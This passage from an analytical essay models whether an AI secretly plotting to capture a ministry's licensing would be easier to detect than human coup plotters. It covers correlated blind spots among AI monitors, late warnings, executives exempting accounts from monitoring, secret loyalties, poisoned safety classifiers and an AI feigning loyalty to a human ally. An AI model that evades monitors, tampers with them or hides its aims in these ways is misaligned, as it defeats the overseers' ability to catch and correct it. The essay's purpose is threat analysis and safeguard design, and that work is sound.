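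These figures are not values of q. One transcript can contain many actions, and the software is supposed to pick out the suspicious ones, so a plotting agent should have a better than average chance of attracting a reader. But that reader may see nothing wrong with a friendly letter to a retired official. The break-even point of one in 57,000 lies between Anthropic's figure and the top of OpenAI's range, so we can't assume that 50,000 records guarantee discovery.

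The results also depend heavily on how often people talk. The invented λ is about 200 times Grimes's highest estimate for people who know the plot, and even the invented μ, for people who don't, is about four times that estimate. If both were 200 times smaller, the AI would be easier to catch than the officers unless q fell below about one in 11 million. At one in a million, the AI would be about nine times as likely to be caught as the officers, but its chance of being caught would still be only 5 per cent.

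### When every monitor misses the same thing

The formula treats each of the AI's 50,000 actions as an independent chance to catch it. That is wrong if the monitors all miss the same kinds of action. For example, a monitor that checks only for hacking will miss all 50,000 actions if each one is a polite letter.

In the top row of the table, where q is 0.0002, the AI was much easier to catch than the officers. It becomes harder to catch than they are if there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitoring misses every action of this kind. If the monitoring does miss them all, only the AI's helpers can expose it, and the chance that they do so is 12 per cent. If it doesn't, discovery is almost certain, as before. The AI's average chance of discovery is therefore 56 per cent. For the human plot, the chance is 63 per cent with the blind spot and 67 per cent without it, an average of 65 per cent.

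If the AI took 500,000 actions instead of 50,000, it would leave more records, but the chance of catching it would still be 56 per cent. Halving the chance of a blind spot, from 50 to 25 per cent, would raise the chance of catching it to 78 per cent. With these inputs, the AI is harder to catch than the human plot whenever the chance of a blind spot is above about 39 per cent.

Engineers know this problem from nuclear power stations. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, warns that failures with a common cause can be a major source of trouble in systems with many backups. If ten valves each fail independently one time in a hundred, all ten fail together once in a hundred billion billion attempts. But if one in a hundred of those failures comes from something that makes every valve fail, such as a bad batch of seals, all ten fail together about once in 10,000 attempts.

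A developer could use several AI models as monitors and hope that they miss different things. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how independent such models' mistakes are, using nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A vote among the nine was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

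Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth with a standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.391, the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same claim 0.5 per cent of the time. If the less accurate model also accepts every false claim that the more accurate one does, the figure is 5 per cent, ten times as high.

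Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by reading their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem of shared errors either.

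None of these studies asked models to recognise a plot, and models that misjudge the same sentences might still disagree about whether a company is a front. But they are quite likely to miss work that looks ordinary, since unusual computer activity set off the security alerts in the 2026 incidents and persuasive messages never did. A bank clerk who has never seen a transcript may be more useful than a tenth AI monitor, because she makes different mistakes.

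Links between front companies can also help investigators, because one company may lead them to the others, but only after somebody recognises the first as a front.

### A warning that comes too late

P counts every discovery made before the campaign ends, however late. Hagen points out that many plots need to stay secret only until they succeed. A late discovery may therefore be useless.

If it takes two months to investigate a warning and stop the campaign, a warning helps only if it comes at least two months before the end. That leaves ten useful months in the officers' year and one in the AI's three-month campaign. With q at 0.00001 and the chances of exposure spread evenly over time, the chance of stopping the human plot is 57 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the AI's campaign. If the response took three months, nobody could stop the AI's campaign, however visible it was.

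Attacks on computers are the extreme case. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an intrusion, documented by the security company CrowdStrike, in which the attacker moved from one computer to another in 27 seconds. Nobody can notice a warning, judge it and get permission to act in that time. Even with an alarm, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping their agents on 19 July.

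Investigations usually take weeks or longer. Anthropic needed about ten days to work out how far the spies using Claude had got in 2025, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. Courts are slower. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro almost three years after the election he had tried to overturn. According to Hagen, Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic work, waited ten years for vindication. Voters in most democracies can replace a national government only every few years.

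The comparison slightly understates how quickly institutions can act, because they can stop a plot without a conviction. Banks can freeze accounts and judges can suspend decisions long before a trial. The AI Security Institute's staff stopped every test run within an hour of starting their review. They could do this because they did not have to prove what the agent had been trying to achieve.

### Can power change hands in three months?

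The AI's campaign in the illustration takes three months, but it might need much longer because the AI would have to wait for people. Officials work out their notice before they leave, and committees meet once a month. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that sessions of its Claude models spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond.

If that were true of the year-long ministry campaign, an AI that did its own share of the work instantly would still take about 42 weeks, only a fifth less time. With q at 0.00001, the chance of catching it would then be 59 per cent, close to the 63 per cent for the officers. The AI could try to hurry the officials, but a consultant who keeps asking about a slow appointment may attract attention.

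On the other hand, people who slow a process down tend to lose their part in it. Pistillo and colleagues expect AI companies to hand more decisions to AI agents for this reason. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, describes an analogy from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, in which a chief executive runs at one fiftieth of the company's speed. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff do ten weeks of work. They mean well, but they gradually learn to work around their boss.

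The deputy minister might welcome an adviser who worked around him. He could let the firm he has never visited draft his licensing decisions, then approve them in weekly batches of forty. Once this became a habit, perhaps within a few weeks, the AI would control the licences.

Some kinds of power also change hands on a fixed date. A campaign that spreads a false story in the last week before an election has to stay hidden only until the vote. Electoral authorities might discover the truth a month later, but a court would need strong evidence to order a new vote.

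A late warning is more useful when people can still undo what was done. A new minister can cancel a licence and dismiss the official who signed it, but would find it much harder to remove a finished power station, or appointees who now decide which licences to cancel. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the similar point that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work once an agent has done something irreversible. A ministry is probably safe from a three-month campaign if each licence needs several signatures and the country's courts can suspend decisions quickly, but it may not be if one tired official signs everything.

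### Can the defenders' AI keep up?

Defenders can use AI too, and it is good at reading. If AI monitors raised q from one in a million to one in 10,000, the chance of catching the AI in the illustration would rise from 16 to over 99 per cent. Anthropic already relies on software for nearly all of this reading.

This assumes that the monitors are trustworthy and have no shared blind spot. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that AI monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem does not prevent it. A person still has to decide what to do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that real human control requires the authority to intervene and enough time for the intervention to change the outcome. Faster reading gives the person who has to decide more time, but that may make no difference if she can only write a report.

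The official overseeing the software may also be badly prepared to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes what researchers call the irony of automation, in which a person finds it harder to intervene reliably as a system becomes more capable. An official who has approved the software's judgement every day for two years has had little practice at spotting a case it gets wrong.

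A ministry could close much of the remaining gap by letting its monitoring AI take small, reversible steps on its own, such as holding a suspicious licence for two days so that a person can check it. If the AI checked 10,000 licences a year and wrongly held one in a hundred, 100 honest applicants would wait two extra days, which seems acceptable. Letting it cancel licences or dismiss officials would be much more dangerous, because another AI could then gain control of the ministry just by taking over the monitor.

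## What changes when the human plotters also use AI?

So far, the officers at the hunting lodge have done nearly everything without AI. But if an AI could run the ministry campaign, people could probably get hold of a similar AI, and some of them might want the ministry too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden takeover by an AI with the 1973 military coup in Chile, where the generals had to find people for every step. An AI that seeks power in the next few years will have human rivals who can use AI for some of those steps, so its plot should be compared with theirs.

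### A coup with hardly anyone in it

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of what human plotters could do with AI. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, political strategy and hacking, which was well beyond the AI of April 2025. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.

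AI could replace many of the people a human plot needs with machines that obey one person. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something much worse. A drone trained to obey the president might not refuse, and it would not tell family about its orders, as a soldier might.

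A leader could also give an AI a secret loyalty by training it to serve somebody's interests without its users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names hostile states and executives at AI companies among those who might benefit. In the scenario that most worries Davidson and his co-authors, the head of an AI company orders its AI workforce to build a loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation builds the loyalty into the next, until the army is using AI that will carry out a coup for him. He is the only person who knows about the loyalty, even though thousands of people may have worked with these models.

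Finally, a few leaders might have much stronger AI than anyone else. At present, somebody would notice a private army long before it was ready, because building one takes many people and a lot of time. Forethought argues that with automated research and factories, a leader could build one quickly and without workers who might report it. Employees already see less of the work than they used to. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents led 26 per cent of AI research and development at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although people still made the most important decisions.

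If each plotter again has a 3 per cent chance of giving the plot away during the year, the eleven at the lodge have about a 28 per cent chance of being detected. With an AI to do the drafting and run the online group, three officers might be enough, which would lower the risk to about 9 per cent. But if the company that provides the AI has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the plot in its logs, the total risk rises to 27 per cent, so using AI to replace eight people gains the plotters almost nothing.

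Rulers face a similar trade-off. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that AI increases a state's capacity but makes its leader dependent on the agents and the companies that provide them. A president who replaces a thousand officials with AI agents no longer has to worry that the officials will object on moral grounds, but the company supplying the agents might.

It is uncertain how soon any of this will become practical. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, already reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption. But a small group that shut down the ministry's computers would still not control its licences.

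### Three directors, one ministry

The three directors below are equally skilled and want control of the same licences.

| Ground | People without AI | People with AI | An AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | They can discuss the incriminating parts in the woods, though their phones and cars may show where they met. | They can still talk in the woods, but whatever they ask the AI to do may end up in a log. | It has no unrecorded way to speak, and it needs notes to remember its plan. |
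| Money | They do most of the work unpaid, so their banks have little to notice. | They need fewer helpers, and a subscription to an AI service looks like an ordinary expense. | It has to pay strangers, usually through somebody else's account. |
| Monitoring | Nobody watches them closely unless the police already suspect them. | The provider may notice a pattern in their requests, unless they run an open-weight model or control the provider. | Its developer may read its reasoning as well as its messages, unless it runs on a server it controls. |
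| Physical presence | They can threaten a judge or occupy a building, but police can follow and arrest them. | They can do the same and run the same risk, at least until robots can replace soldiers. | It must hire someone for every physical task and cannot easily check the result. |
| Informants | Every plotter knows the aim and could reveal it. | Fewer people know the aim, but the AI or its provider might report them. | Perhaps no person knows the aim, and its copies may not report one another. |
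| Speed | They work in the evenings and wait for one another. | They can prepare in days what used to take months, but officials still take their time. | It works day and night, but it waits for the same officials. |

How much AI helps the officers depends on where they run it. If they use a hosted model through an ordinary account, the provider might catch them, as Anthropic caught the spies who used Claude, and the AI's campaign might then be no easier to detect than theirs. If they run an open-weight model on a laptop at the lodge, they can plan in private and still have an AI do the work. An AI acting alone seems easier to detect than officers who do this.

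### When the plotter is in charge of the monitoring

Now suppose the plotter runs the company that developed the AI and wants the ministry's licences for her data centres. She tells her security team to stop monitoring her account because she is negotiating confidential deals. This may annoy them, but it's a fairly normal request from a chief executive. Her AI then writes the 2,000 letters, and nobody at the company sees any of them.

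Forethought expects that leaders could demand unmonitored access in this way, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and thinks employees would find it hard to stop them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) adds that senior executives can often override security controls and may influence the reviews meant to catch them. It cites Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when powerful people are not accountable.

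The AI agent can't ask for an exemption like this without somebody wondering why. It would have to break into the monitoring system or deceive the people who run it, and either might expose it before it sent its first letter.

A head of state may find it even easier to hide a plot than a company head. According to Forethought, government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data, and legislatures often lack the access or skill to check for themselves. FAI, an American technology policy think tank, points to a conflict of interest in the United States. The executive branch has good reason to check whether an AI secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but no such reason to check whether it favours the executive branch. Every institution now able to evaluate the most advanced models is part of that branch.

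The best argument for the visibility claim is probably that an AI acting alone has to work under monitors that somebody else controls, whereas the most dangerous human plotters may lawfully control the monitors themselves. The argument applies to very few people, and it doesn't show that an AI would be easier to catch than the officers. But those few people may account for much of the danger. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AI doesn't take over first. These are guesses, and the wide range reflects how little evidence there is.

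The AI's disadvantage may also shrink as companies hand more of the monitoring to AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect AI to be developing its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. An AI with authority over the monitors could exempt itself as easily as the chief executive can. It might not need that authority if it could tamper with a monitor's training. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 doctored examples gave a safety classifier a hidden weakness but left it working well enough that testing might not reveal the change.

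### An AI with a powerful ally

An AI could also gain the chief executive's protection by working for her. Suppose she asks it to help her win the licences. It does, and she exempts its account from monitoring. Several of the people it recommends for the appointments office will follow its advice after she has what she wants. She believes she is directing the campaign, which is mostly true for the first six months.

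Forethought allows that people might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and succeed until the AI takes power for itself. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a post that introduced the report, one participant imagined AIs that keep a human leader in place for a while because it is convenient for international politics, and let him believe he is in charge. The participant asked whether that should count as a takeover by a person or by an AI. It's hard to see how an investigator would settle the question if the people discussing it cannot.

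In the ministry case, investigators would find a chief executive with an obvious motive, an unmonitored account and a set of payments to consultants. They would detect the plot, recognise it and attribute it to someone who was guilty, but miss the AI's role. This is a worse mistake than blaming a foreign government, because all the evidence against her is true and nobody has much reason to keep looking. If her successor kept the same AI, the campaign could continue.

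The chief executive's need for secrecy would also protect the AI from her scrutiny. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that someone attempting a coup cannot easily get others to check the AI, since most of them would oppose the coup. The chief executive employs hundreds of experts who could examine the AI's work, but she can't show it to any of them.

This alliance does carry a risk for the AI, because it now has a knowing participant who might confess, boast, or have her phone seized over something else, as happened to Mauro Cid in Brazil. Her saved conversations might also show which of them first suggested capturing the appointments office. On the invented figures above, the alliance still seems worthwhile for the AI, which would be accepting a 3 per cent risk that she gives the plot away to avoid a 20 per cent risk that the provider notices.

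An AI that hopes to gain power would still have to find a company head who wants to capture a ministry. Most presumably don't, and an AI that sounded them out one by one would soon meet somebody who called the security team. The danger is greater if the plotter makes the first approach, because the AI could then wait until a person with the right job asks it for help.

### Safeguards against both

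The post introducing the report says that many safeguards would work against both coups and AI takeovers. Audits for hidden loyalties are an obvious candidate, but the best evidence so far is discouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open-weight model to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that could help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it and otherwise behaved almost normally.

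The researchers then tried five standard ways of getting a model to reveal a hidden aim. None worked unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best method revealed the loyalty only 17 per cent of the time. Checking the training data worked better, because another AI model could pick out many of the doctored conversations.

That check depends on somebody having doctored the data. If an AI developed its own desire for power by accident during training, there might be no suspicious examples to find and no politician to ask about. Auditors would have to look for the aim itself. They have had some success with models that don't hide their aims. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person and an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without wrongly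 accusing either of two harmless ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, on which auditors can practise. Audits could therefore help catch a plot directed by a human or an AI, but an audit designed to detect an executive's tampering may miss an aim that an AI developed by accident.

Monitoring that no single leader controls looks more promising. If the chief executive needed the agreement of two other people, one of them outside the company, to exempt her account, she would have to explain why she wanted the exemption. The same rule would keep the AI from hiding its activity behind an exemption she had granted herself, whether it was working for her or alone. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends applying such rules to executives as well as staff, and getting the tools that evaluate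 an AI from a different source than the AI itself. For governments, Forethought proposes treating logs of AI use as federal records and sending automatic warnings to a congressional committee or a special court.

One reason for optimism is Forethought's argument that AIs are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they think out loud and create records as they work. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) makes a similar point about training, but admits that it may be hard to monitor AI much more capable than people. A president who replaced his officials with AI would therefore leave better evidence against himself, provided that somebody else could read it.

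Whoever gets to read the logs will have their own interests too. A participant in the discussion of the post worried that leaders would use the threat of coups as an excuse to put their allies in charge of supervising AI companies. Giving the logs to members of several political parties would make this harder, but it would also make military secrets harder to keep.

An engineer who notices that the chief executive's account is exempt also needs somewhere safe to report it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Since the start of 2026, a California law has protected some AI whistleblowers and required certain companies to set up anonymous channels, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. But AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing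 Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that whistleblowing laws can leave safety researchers unprotected. Because these researchers look for problems as part of their work, an employer may argue that one who reported a problem was "merely doing their job". Safety researchers are the people most likely to notice a misbehaving AI, so protecting them would help against plots directed by either a human or an AI.

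### Safeguards that need a human culprit

Some of the report's other proposals would do much less against an AI acting alone. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups. This could stop the officers, but an AI running its own campaign has no request to refuse. The report also proposes that reviewers compare people's requests to an AI with their official duties. This check might flag a deputy minister who asked for a list of loyal candidates in every department, but the consultancy's staff have asked only for market reports.

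AI informants have a similar limitation. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that agents inside AI companies report misconduct they come across, such as a user switching off security alerts and opening a route for sending data out. It says such reporting will probably be most useful against people for now, because a company that finds a misaligned AI can usually inspect and correct it directly. Even against people, the company or its chief executive could sabotage the reporting channel.

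The threat of prison also works only on people. Banerjee and Aarne write that a human insider who tampers with an AI faces criminal prosecution, while an AI that does so faces retraining or decommissioning. Retraining would be little threat to an AI that already expects its developer to replace it.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. It still thinks they would help, partly because removing some of them would require other people's consent, and partly because many leaders would consider a coup only if they had an easy opportunity. The second reason seems right about the chief executive, who might never have thought of capturing the ministry if her account had been monitored from the start.

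Hadshar has since expressed doubts about relying on measures aimed at particular plots. In December 2025 she told Qureshi, a podcast host, that audits for secret loyalties could shift the danger from one group to another instead of reducing it. If audits stopped company heads but not presidents, for example, presidents might have fewer rivals. She also thinks a small group could gain control without a coup, while elections continue and most people grow richer. A whistleblower would then have no particular event to report. Her preferred remedies include giving legislators, judges and journalists access to the best AI, so they can work out what is happening.

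A harsher objection, raised in the discussion of the post, is that stopping human plotters might do more harm than good if a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover and be only a tenth as bad. The reply was that each safeguard has to be judged separately, because many of them reduce both risks. The objection has some force against a measure that stops only people, but very little against a rule that keeps the chief executive from switching off the monitors, since an AI would benefit if she did, whether or not it was working for her.
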